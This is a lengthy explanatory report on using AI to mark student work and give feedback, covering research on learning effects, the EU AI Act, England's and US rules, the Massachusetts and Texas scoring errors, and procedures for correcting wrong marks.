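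### AI as a second marker

Teachers avoid anchoring if they mark the work first and the AI marks it separately. In *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025) propose this arrangement after testing GPT-4o and a smaller version on 70 handwritten exams. The models tended to mark more generously than the instructors, and their scores followed the instructors' much more closely when the prompt included model answers. The researchers recommend using AI to find marks that need another look and leaving the marking to people.

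Their rule for choosing exams starts with the difference *d* between the AI's mark and the teacher's. If *d̄* is the average difference across the class and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, someone re-marks the exam when *d* is outside the range

*d̄* ± 1.96 × *s*

Suppose the AI gives 4 more marks than the teacher on average and *s* is 5. The range is then −5.8 to 13.8, so an exam to which the AI gives 15 more marks than the teacher goes back for re-marking, but one with a difference of 6 does not. Because the rule subtracts the average difference, an AI that marks too high overall doesn't cause the whole class's exams to be sent back. But the rule picks out about one exam in twenty however good or bad the marking is, because poor marking widens the range.

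It also doesn't account for the consequences of a disagreement. In AlGhamdi's study, the AI's total marks correlated very strongly with the teacher's (0.97) but averaged 0.68 marks higher. AlGhamdi points out that this matters most to students near a grade boundary. A department could therefore also re-mark any exam to which the two markers would give different grades, even if their totals are only two marks apart.

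When the marks agree, the teacher may become too confident. If two markers' errors each have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ, the error in their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If each marker's errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 6 marks and the two sets of errors are unrelated, averaging the marks reduces σ to 4.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both markers overrate fluent writing, σ falls only to 5.7, so the second opinion adds very little.

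Professionals can find it hard to allow for this. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Teachers may combine marks differently, but the experiment shows that, besides accepting bad advice, a reviewer can give too little weight to advice that is correct. When the marks differ, having someone else re-mark the work without seeing either mark is safer than asking the first teacher to reconsider.

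Using AI as a second marker saves no time, since the teacher still marks everything and someone has to resolve the disagreements. It makes most sense when teachers would mark the exam anyway and a wrong mark would stay on a student's record. For comments on a draft, the teacher would have to write a full set by hand before the AI's could serve as a check.

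## Keeping automated feedback from displacing teaching

Automated feedback can leave a class worse off even when every comment is correct, fair and approved by the teacher. If a comment on a student's Versailles paragraph supplies the missing link between reparations and votes, the student can copy it without working it out. A teacher who only skims the comments may not find out that a third of the class has misread the same source. Students who get every answer from the software also have less reason to ask the teacher questions.

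The evidence for these losses is uneven. Researchers have run several randomised experiments on whether AI help leaves students knowing less. Work on what teachers know about their students, and on the exchange between teachers and students, consists mostly of classroom pilots, interviews and arguments.

### Less thinking by students

The best-known warning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students in the autumn of 2023. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, each on a different topic, and then took a test on each topic without help. Researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems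 than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on the tests (for example, about 50 out of 100 if students without AI averaged 60). Students with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI and did about as well on the tests.

According to The Hechinger Report, students often asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer. The ordinary chatbot also got only half the problems right, and its method was wrong 42% of the time, whereas the hint version had the correct solutions in its prompt. Because the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how much they gave away, the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed to the drop. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would remove one cause of the drop but make copying more tempting.

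The students with the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and those with the hint version thought they had done better on the test than they had. A school that asks students whether a tool helps them learn could get a misleading answer.

The experiment tested help during practice, not comments on finished work. A student who has handed in a paragraph has already made an attempt, so the risk arises during revision. The comment "Add that angry voters turned to parties that promised to stop paying" would improve the Versailles paragraph without giving the student any practice in explaining a cause. The Michigan economics trial is consistent with this worry, since AI-assisted comments raised the scores of revised essays but made no significant difference to scores on a later test.

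AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates who learned a new topic with access to AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test than those without it, and the gain was still there a week later. This was partly because students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information. The result is compatible with the Turkish one if the effect depends on which work the AI takes over. The chatbot solved the problems that the Turkish students needed to practise solving, whereas the undergraduates needed to understand a topic, and writing sentences was perhaps not the most useful way to spend their time. Similarly, a tool that writes the causal link for history students does the work they most need to learn, while one that corrects their spelling does little of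 it.

### Correcting one's own mistakes

A November 2026 experiment comes closer to feedback on finished work, because the AI stepped in only after an attempt. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, asked 400 American adults to turn descriptions of fences into equations. In one problem, a rectangular yard with sides *x* and *y* had 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needed none. After each of three practice problems, participants received one of four kinds of feedback, chosen at random for each person:

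- the correct equation
- the correct equation with a standard explanation
- the same explanation plus an AI comment on the participant's own mistake
- a conversation with an AI tutor that asked questions and withheld the answer

One participant answered the gate problem with x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then how a 10-foot gate would change it. The participant subtracted a whole side. The tutor asked whether the gate filled the entire side, and the participant wrote the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

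Participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64%) in this way. On harder versions of the practised problems, they scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than people who had read explanations. If the tutor had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur just under 5% of the time, so the evidence is not strong. The tutored participants did no better on two questions that went beyond what they had practised. They also spent 13.3 minutes on the session, compared with about 7 for the others, who might have caught up if they had spent another six minutes on more problems. Still, the tutored participants found the session less frustrating and more interesting than the others did, and the researchers had predicted no benefit.

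Asher and colleagues found no evidence that adding an AI comment explaining a participant's own mistake worked better than the standard explanation alone, and neither reliably beat showing the correct answer. Participants nevertheless rated explanations as more helpful. Personalised comments could do more in other settings, because the standard explanation may have made the AI comment redundant and all the participants were beginners.

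Students may make little use of an AI tutor that waits for them to ask for help. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 American middle schools. The median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khanmigo raised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the same as Khan Academy's exercises achieve without it. A review of 36 studies found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations for human tutoring.

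Written feedback should therefore leave the student something to do. A question such as "How did anger about reparations turn into votes?" does this, but a student can paste it into a chatbot. A teacher can guard against that by having students write the revised sentence in class, or by assigning a similar paragraph on a different cause a week later.

### What the average of 41 studies can show

If AI feedback often replaced thinking, one might expect students who receive it to learn less than students who receive comments from people. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, combined 41 studies with 4,813 students and found no significant overall difference. For each study, they calculated roughly

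*g* = (average with AI feedback − average with human feedback) / standard deviation of the scores

A positive *g* means students with AI feedback did better. The researchers pooled the studies that measured performance once, and separately pooled those that measured improvement.

| Outcome | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on a task (11 articles) | 0.25 | −0.11 to 0.60 | −0.87 to 1.37 |
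| Improvement from before to after (14 articles) | 0.36 | −0.37 to 1.1 | −2.21 to 2.93 |

On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 marks, the first row means that students with AI feedback scored 2.5 marks higher on average. The confidence interval means that the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.1 marks lower to 6 marks higher. The prediction interval is wider because it applies to the result of one new study, which could range from 8.7 marks lower to 13.7 higher. A school that adopts a tool is like a new study, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in its own classrooms.

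Kaliisa and colleagues describe AI feedback in their abstract as "potentially as effective as human feedback", but in their discussion they warn against treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that the two are equal. The first row suggests that AI feedback is not much worse on average for a single piece of work. The second row doesn't rule out a substantial disadvantage.

The studies are also old and narrow. The researchers searched for them in January 2024. Twenty of the 41 used rule-based programs, often grammar checkers, and only five used generative AI. Thirty-three concerned language and writing. Standard checks showed no sign of publication bias, in which unfavourable results go unpublished, but these checks easily miss it with only 11 or 14 articles. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which pooled 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses, found strong evidence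 of severe publication bias in the wider field.

More importantly, the average compares two sources of comments, so it doesn't measure what happens to a class when its teacher stops reading the work. Kaliisa and colleagues point out that the studies mostly measured outcomes that are easy to quantify, and did not cover whether feedback built students' confidence or made them feel safe to make mistakes.

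The review offers some evidence for using AI to supplement a teacher's feedback rather than replace it. Of 11 studies that compared feedback from a teacher alone with feedback from both a teacher and AI, six found a significant benefit from the combination and one found a significant harm. This is encouraging but far from settled, because the outcomes ranged from essay scores to engagement and counting significant results is a crude method.

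### What teachers learn from reading the work

Marking also helps teachers decide what to teach next. In a commentary published by EdSurge (2026), a teacher describes using early assessments to plan lessons, teaching every class the same fundamentals but spending longer on whatever each class found hard. A history teacher who reads thirty paragraphs on Versailles and sees that eighteen stop at "people were angry" can plan the next lesson around that problem.

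Software can report patterns like this too, possibly more reliably than a teacher tired from marking. In spring 2025, 21 secondary teachers in Washington State tried the platform Colleague AI with more than 600 students for seven weeks. It summarised each student's conversations with its chatbot and listed the class's most common questions and mistakes. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) reports that teachers rated 94% of the class reports useful for planning. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the platform.

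The teachers also judged 72% of class reports and 64% of reports on individual students to be mostly or completely representative of their own understanding. The largest mismatch concerned curious students who had used their conversations to see what the AI could do. The reports tended to describe them as less engaged and in need of more academic support.

Teachers could spot this mistake because they already knew the students from ordinary lessons. A teacher who had relied on the reports since September might have found the description of a bored, struggling student plausible. A seven-week pilot with experienced teachers can't show whether teachers' knowledge of their students fades, and Liu and colleagues did not compare teachers who read student work with teachers who didn't. The claim that automated feedback leaves teachers knowing less is therefore still an argument without direct evidence,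 although it is easy to see how it could happen.

A department could easily test whether teachers understand their students less well when they read only automated reports. For a term, half the teachers could read the student work behind the automated comments while the other half read only the reports. All of them would then predict which students could explain a new cause without help. If the teachers who read the work predicted better, the department would know that teachers lose some of that understanding when they rely on the reports.

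### The exchange between teacher and student

An international team of researchers has written a manifesto with ten principles for feedback in the age of AI, according to the University of Surrey. They treat feedback as a process and a relationship, not a set of corrections, and say that more feedback is not necessarily better for learning. Suppose the teacher asks how anger turned into votes for the Nazis, and the student says that the party promised to stop paying reparations. The teacher can ask why that promise won so few votes in 1928 and so many in 1930, and return to the question next month when the class reaches the Depression.

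This is a reasoned position about what feedback should be, but it doesn't measure what happens without that kind of feedback. An AI tutor can also ask a good follow-up question, as the fence experiment showed. But better software won't address the argument's point that students care who is asking.

Some students want their teacher to read their work. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, studied 19 of the teachers in the Washington pilot, whose students submitted 936 pieces of work. One science teacher asked a class whether AI could grade everything, and all the students said no. They wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions, though they liked the idea of using the software to check work before handing it in. The teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than their own, so the students' objection was not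 simply about quality. Teachers writing in eSchool News' *Grading student writing with AI* (2025) also argue that students "write to be heard".

Teachers in Punjab also limited their use of AI for reasons other than accuracy. Farooq and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 teachers they interviewed did not use AI to encourage or emotionally support students. Several at government schools would not even use it to mark quizzes with an answer key, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's effort.

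It is harder to show that automated feedback reduces the exchange. In the Washington pilot, an average of only 8.7% of students submitted their work more than once. This is weak evidence that students ignored the comments, because teachers could switch resubmission off, and in one classroom two-thirds of students resubmitted. One English teacher's students came with more questions, but they were asking about the software rather than their writing. They couldn't understand why such positive comments came with a low score.

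The evidence that learners work harder when they feel seen is weaker than some advocates suggest. Hardman's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Generated Feedback* draws on a small pilot by Morris and Maes to argue that learners work harder when they feel accountable to a real person. In a later study of a coding tutorial, Morris and Maes asked participants whether they felt that someone was paying attention to their work. Answers did not differ between groups, whether the label named an AI or a human and whether or not participants believed it. Feeling attended to therefore probably doesn't explain why people who believed the human label worked longer. The researchers suggest that detailed comments on people's own work may make them feel that someone is paying attention, whatever the source.

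Students may need a teacher's attention for reasons that a few survey questions in a one-hour tutorial can't capture, since a stranger online has no history with them and won't see them again. The best randomised evidence from real schools concerns teaching materials, not feedback. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish schools an AI assistant, which most used for lecture notes, exercises and syllabuses. Motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations among these teachers' students. Average achievement did not change, but it fell among students of lower-performing teachers. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* notes that the researchers didn't observe any lessons, so their suggestion that the materials lacked the teacher's personal voice is a guess. The result is only a reason to measure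 motivation when introducing a feedback tool.

### The workload case, and two uses for the time

Against these worries stands a very large pile of essays. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, imagines an economics class of 50 students who each write 1,500 words. An instructor who reads every essay once and writes 200 words on each gets through

50 × (1,500 + 200) = 85,000 words

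which is almost the length of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, for a single assignment. Marking seems to be especially wearing. *They Want You To Read Their Work* cites a 2021 study by Jerrim and Sims in which one extra hour of marking a week went with a larger drop in teachers' wellbeing than four extra hours of teaching. A teacher who leaves the profession from exhaustion gives no feedback at all.

Of the 85,000 words, the instructor must read 75,000 and write 10,000. The instructor learns about the students mainly by reading, but writing probably takes longer. Suppose the instructor reads 250 words a minute, writes comments at 20 words a minute, and needs three minutes per essay to check and correct comments that software has drafted.

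| Arrangement | Reading essays | Comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor reads and writes | 5 hours | 8 hours 20 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Instructor reads, software drafts | 5 hours | 2 hours 30 minutes | 7 hours 30 minutes |
| Software does everything | None | None | None |

On these assumptions, the middle arrangement solves much of the workload problem. It saves nearly six hours, and the instructor still reads every essay. But the speeds are guesses, and the saving may not appear in practice. The Michigan assistants took about as long with AI as without it, though they wrote more with it.

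The teacher could spend the 5 hours 50 minutes talking to students. That allows seven minutes each, enough to ask how anger turned into votes and hear the answer. Hardman recommends having AI comment frequently on low-stakes work so that the teacher can spend the saved time with students. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a somewhat similar course. AI did the routine marking, people reviewed the doubtful cases, and the teacher moved from lecturing towards finding out where students were confused. Half of the 18 students admitted that they rarely or only sometimes thought for themselves before asking AI, so the teacher still had plenty to work on with them. The course shows that the arrangement is workable, but it had no comparison group and so can't show that students learned more.

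The other way to use the saved time is to teach more students. At nine minutes per essay, the instructor could cover 88 students in the original 13 hours 20 minutes, 38 more than before. This may be the right choice if those 38 would otherwise have no place on the course. But then no student gets the seven minutes saved on each essay, and the instructor has to get to know 88 people instead of 50. Because the same software allows either use, an institution that promises staff more time with students should say where the hours will go before it introduces the tool, and check afterwards.

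Instructors can also rest for some of the time they save. If marking is much more tiring than teaching, an instructor who swaps three hours of writing comments for two hours of conversation with students and an hour off may do both jobs better.

### Signs that a tool is replacing teaching

Teachers can best tell whether students are learning by comparing their first drafts with their revised ones. If revised paragraphs rise from 2 marks to 3.5 over a term but first drafts still get 2, the tool is fixing the paragraphs without students learning to write better ones themselves. Revisions that repeat the wording of the comments also suggest this.

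Teachers can check how well they know their students in a few minutes. Before opening the software's report, a teacher can pick five students at random, write down what each finds hardest, and later compare the notes with the students' next piece of unaided work. A teacher who regularly can't name a student's main difficulty is probably no longer reading enough student work. Another warning sign is that lessons no longer change after an assignment.

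How teachers revise the comments also matters. Tutors in the LearnLM trial mostly edited for pace and tone, which required them to notice how a particular student was getting on. One teacher in Washington pasted the AI's feedback into a chatbot and asked for "one paragraph in teacher voice". That is harmless if the teacher has read the student's work, but otherwise the comments falsely suggest that they have. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, an engineering teacher describes removing the feature that could send students grades and comments before the teacher had reviewed them.

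Fewer questions from students can be a good or bad sign. The tool may be answering questions about where commas go, which leaves more time to discuss more important things. But if students also stop asking about causes and evidence, the teacher should find out which students have gone quiet and talk to them first.

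## Setting institutional rules and correcting errors

A school or university has to make some decisions about automated feedback that individual teachers can't, preferably before it buys the tool. A teacher who reviews every comment carefully still can't stop the supplier from changing the model during the school year, and a student who gets a wrong mark needs a way to appeal if the teacher won't change it.

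### What an institution has to decide

The most important decision is which uses to permit, and it should depend on what happens when the tool is wrong. A teacher can correct a bad comment on a draft in the next lesson, but a wrong mark in an end-of-year grade can later keep a student off a course.

The way staff use a tool also changes over time. For example, a teacher who can't choose between two grades in June might look up the scores a practice tool gave the student's paragraphs. Those scores then count towards the grade, although nobody tested them for that purpose. The institution therefore needs a rule about what staff may do with practice data, as well as a list of approved tools.

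Before buying a feedback tool, an institution should ask the supplier for evidence. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for England, tells suppliers to support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". The institution can ask what share of comments were wrong, in which subject and age group, with which version of the model, and who judged them. Satisfaction ratings are not a substitute for this information. The institution can then run its own pilot. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before the model changes and to provide a copy of everything the tool produces, because the institution can't correct errors later without them.

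To comment on a paragraph, a tool needs the paragraph, the question and the rubric, but not the student's name. The school can send a random number instead and keep the list that links numbers to students. Including a label such as race or language status can make the feedback worse. Under England's standards, suppliers shouldn't train models on students' data without a lawful basis, or use a child's writing commercially without permission from a parent or guardian.

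A school that withholds group labels from the tool should still keep them in its own records and match them to the marks afterwards, because without them it can't check whether marks differ between groups. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a recent amendment to the EU's main law on AI extended the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias.

A specific person, not just a department, also has to review the output. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends evidence of a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a way to escalate problems and a record of what happened. Teachers also need time to do the reviewing.

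Students need to know what the software did, what the teacher did, and how to appeal. The appeals rule should give a deadline and state whether an appeal can lower a mark. Whoever hears the appeal should mark the work without seeing the earlier mark, to avoid anchoring.

### Which tools the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, a list of such uses, has four entries for education:

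- deciding on admission, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing the level of education that someone will receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

The entry on learning outcomes matters most for feedback. It covers cases where the outcomes "are used to steer the learning process" (quoted in Media and Learning, 2026). Read literally, this could include a practice tool. For example, a comment that the Versailles paragraph never links anger to votes evaluates what the student has learned and steers what the student does next.

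The European Commission interprets the entry more narrowly in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). In its view, the entry covers only systems used for summative assessment, because only they significantly influence a student's path. Tutoring and feedback tools that support learning along the way are not high-risk. Neither are tools that students choose for themselves, unless these lead to a recognised credential.

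The Commission's examples show how easily a tool can become high-risk. A system that analyses tests counting towards a final evaluation and proposes grades is high-risk. A learning assistant that gives practice feedback is also high-risk if its end-of-unit reports include grades that the teacher uses to decide the final grade. A teacher who looks up practice scores when setting final grades is using the tool in much the same way.

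This reading fits the law's purpose, since a single practice comment rarely affects anyone's career, but it fits the wording about steering less well. The draft lists recommending remedial modules as one purpose of evaluation, and a tool that gave a student easier material for a year could hold that student back even if it never awarded a grade.

The guidelines are not binding either, so courts could interpret the Act differently even after the European Commission adopts the final version. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, took comments until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

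A system on the list can still escape the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's text of *Article 6* allows this for a system that does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
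- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

In the Commission's examples, proposing grades is enough to make a tool high-risk, even though a supplier might argue that a draft mark is only preparation for the teacher's decision. The Commission would exempt tools that do much less, such as one that averages a student's existing grades, one that checks an exam paper for ambiguous wording, and one that flags a sudden change in a teacher's marking.

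An AI second marker resembles the tool that flags unusual marking, but it finds discrepancies by evaluating the student's work, so a supplier would be unwise to assume that the exemption applies.

None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about them. The Commission expects that the education systems on the list will often do this. A marking tool that builds a record of each student's strengths and weaknesses is probably profiling them, so few marking products are likely to be exempt.

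### What the duties are, and when they start

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of what the article calls "automation bias".

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act mentions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that its causes don't match the way the law divides responsibility between a system's suppliers and its users. In marking, for example, the supplier decides whether the teacher sees the AI's mark before reading the essay, while the school decides how many essays the teacher must review in an evening, and a poor choice by either can defeat the other's precautions.

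Awareness is also a modest aim, since the teachers in the Greek experiment stayed too close to the suggested marks even though they were sceptical of AI grading.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, sets out the duties of the school or university. The institution must follow the supplier's instructions and choose overseers who have the competence, training, authority and support they need. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. If the institution has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

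These duties do not apply to marking tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission proposed changes in November 2025. The resulting amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review explains that it postponed the start date for education and the other uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The new date is in *Article 113*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

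The delay gives suppliers sixteen more months, but it doesn't suspend the whole Act. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU's data-protection law already applies too. A university that signs a three-year contract in December 2026 should ask the supplier how it will meet the delayed duties.

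### Which rules bind in England and the US

England has no equivalent of Annex III for feedback tools. The department's product standards, updated in January 2026, are guidance, mainly for suppliers. Education minister Olivia Bailey described them to Parliament that month as safeguards that developers "must meet", according to Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026), but the document mostly sets out what the department expects. The binding rules are in older laws, such as the UK's data-protection law and the Equality Act 2010, which the standards could help schools and suppliers follow.

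Several of the standards address problems that researchers have found in feedback. Suppliers should test each new version of a model before releasing it. Products should not flatter students or express unjustified confidence, and by default they should give hints first and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. Suppliers also need a formal complaints procedure for safety problems with the software, but the school has to provide a separate route for students who think a mark is too low.

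Public exams have their own regulator, Ofqual, so following the department's standards doesn't give a school permission to let software mark work that counts towards a GCSE.

In the US, states run their own school tests and decide how to score them. Schools that take federal money must follow two federal laws, whatever software they use. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 limits the sharing of student records, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination. Neither law sets an acceptable error rate for feedback tools.

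| Rule | Where | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's ban on inferring students' emotions | EU | Binding |
| AI Act's duties for high-risk marking tools | EU | Law, but applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Commission's draft guidelines on what is high-risk | EU | Advice |
| Product safety standards | England | Advice |
| Data-protection law and the Equality Act | England | Binding |
| FERPA and Title VI | US | Binding on schools that take federal money |

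The Commission has also revised its advice for teachers and school leaders on AI and student data. The new edition covers generative AI and is likewise non-binding, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

### The Massachusetts scoring error

Massachusetts was interested in automated scoring long before it had a public failure with the technology. According to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019), the state was interested because students, parents and schools could get the results of the state test, MCAS, sooner. By 2025, an AI system was scoring the essays using examples that people had scored. People also scored 10% of the essays so the state could compare the two sets of scores.

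In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' preliminary scores didn't match their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, judged two of the scores to be off by one and two points. She re-rated a third essay from 0 to 6 out of 7.

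The district reported the problem to the state's education department, whose testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department said that scores in randomly selected batches were also rechecked. About 1,400 of some 750,000 essays (0.19%) had wrong scores. The department said the problem was over by early August and described the cause only as a temporary technical issue.

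The department also said the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That can't be right if there were 1,400 essays, which would average nearly ten per district. The smaller figure may be an average per school.

The comparison with human scores should have revealed the fault but apparently didn't. A shortage of human readers was probably not the main problem, although Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people score 10% of the essays might not be enough. If the faulty scores were scattered at random, about 140 of them would have been among the 75,000 essays that people also read.

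In a sample of that size, 140 bad scores could easily go unnoticed. If people and the AI normally differ by two points or more on 5% of essays, that makes 3,750 disagreements, and another 140 would raise the rate only from 5.0% to 5.2%. Someone watching the overall rate would see nothing unusual, but checking every essay with a gap of at least four points would soon reveal a 0 that should have been a 6. This is only a plausible account, because the state has not publicly explained how it compared the scores. The fault could also have arisen after the comparison, or in essays outside the sample.

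A simple check caught the scoring errors. Each year the department sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems before families get the full reports in the autumn. A teacher who knew the students could object while the scores were still provisional. But the correction depended on somebody in Lowell reading the essays. A one-point error or an undeserved 6 would probably have gone uncorrected.

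### What appeals can miss

Texas has much more experience with appeals. In December 2023, its education agency began using an automated engine to score written answers on the state tests, with people reviewing at least a quarter of the scores, according to The Texas Tribune. The engine imitates human scores and is not a chatbot.

Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports that requests to rescore reading answers rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. After people rescored the answers, the state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about twice as many as the year before. The share of requests that succeeded fell from roughly 31% to about 21%, but that still leaves schools to find a lot of mistakes.

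Of the scores that went up after schools challenged them, computers had given 58% and people had given 42%. If people give only about a quarter of all scores and both kinds of marker were equally accurate, computers should account for about three-quarters of the corrections, so the 58% is poor evidence against the software. It doesn't prove that the software is better either, because schools chose which scores to challenge and the answers that people read may have been harder to score.

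Appeals are a biased way to find errors because hardly anyone appeals against a mark that is too high. If the tool has central tendency bias, appeals will correct some strong students' marks but leave weak students overestimating their work. Students also differ in how willing they are to complain and in whether they have a parent or teacher who knows how, so an institution that relies on appeals will mostly find the errors that affect confident students.

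The Texas agency also reviews some scores without waiting for a complaint. In one annual review, experts rescored short typed answers that the automated engine had not graded, and nine schools and five districts received higher ratings as a result. Marking errors can therefore affect schools and districts as well as students, and they can be caused by people or by non-AI software.

### A procedure for correcting errors

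Suppose a university uses a tool to draft marks for 400 history exams, but the tool can't read answers written in two columns, so it gives four scripts zero. The lecturers confirm three of the zeros without opening the scripts, and one of the three students affected appeals.

The department can correct this only if it logged enough beforehand. For each script it needs the student's number, the text as the tool read it, the rubric, the instructions, the model version, the date, the draft mark and any change the lecturer made. The text as the tool read it is easy to leave out, but here it shows that the problem was the layout, not the student's history. Six months of logs, the EU's minimum, may also be too short. A student who gets a mark in October may appeal nine months later, after receiving a degree classification in July, so the department should keep the logs until the appeal deadline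 has passed.

Regular checks should have caught the problem before the appeal. If someone had re-marked a random 10% of the scripts, the chance of including at least one of the four bad ones would have been

1 − (360 × 359 × 358 × 357) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.35

Massachusetts had so many essays that a 10% sample was almost certain to contain faulty scores. In a department of this size, a 10% sample misses the fault about two times in three. Reading every zero would have taken a few minutes and found all four. A department should therefore check a random sample, which can reveal unexpected faults, and also require someone to read suspicious cases, such as zeros, full marks and any mark far from the student's usual level.

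Once the department confirms the error, it should stop releasing marks from the tool and look for other affected students. It can search the logs for scripts in two columns instead of waiting for more appeals. Some students may have lost only a few marks, because they changed their layout halfway through, and would never have thought to complain.

Lecturers who haven't seen the old marks should then re-mark the affected scripts. Any mark that was too low should go up. The department should decide before any error occurs what to do about marks that were too high, and apply the same rule to everyone. For practice work, it should always tell students that their mark was too high, because otherwise they have no reason to improve. Lowering a final mark months later is harder to justify if the student has already turned down a resit because of the original mark. But leaving the mark unchanged is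 unfair if students are competing for a limited number of places.

Correcting the mark may not undo all of the error's consequences. If a student lost a prize or a place on a course because of the zero, somebody has to reopen that decision too.

The department should write to every affected student, including those who never noticed the error. If a comment was wrong, the message should identify it, apologise and give the right advice. A notice that some feedback "may have been inaccurate" would leave the student to guess which comments were wrong. A teacher could instead write, "On 3 March the feedback tool told you that your paragraph explains how anger about reparations led to votes for the Nazis. It doesn't yet. Add a sentence on what the party promised, and I'll read it on Thursday."

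The department should also send the supplier a report with anonymised examples, because other universities probably have students who write in columns. When the supplier has fixed the fault, the department should add the four bad scripts to its old test set and rerun the set before using the tool again. It should also rerun the set whenever the supplier changes the model, since a new version can bring back an old fault.

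### Are such rules worth the trouble?

In a small school where only one teacher uses the tool, these checks may take more time than the tool saves. A pilot of 149 comments takes about seven and a half hours, while an instructor with 50 essays might save just under six hours on each assignment. The time saved would therefore exceed the pilot time only after the second assignment, not counting any work on logs or appeals. Ten instructors with similar classes would save about 58 hours on the first assignment alone, far more than the same pilot takes. Schools that teach the same course can share a pilot, and a supplier can do more of the testing than any single school.

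Burdensome rules can also do harm by leading people to use AI secretly. A student who isn't allowed a tested tool at school can open a chatbot at home, and a teacher who faces a twelve-page form can paste essays into one without telling anybody. This is a good argument for keeping the rules for practice comments short, but a much weaker one for final marks. If marking with AI saves time only when nobody checks the marks, students bear the consequences of the errors that nobody catches.

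Another objection is that institutions will follow the rules on paper and change nothing in practice. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economics institute ZEW, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea". A university could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority to reject the AI's marks, but that reviewer could still approve 200 of them in twenty minutes.

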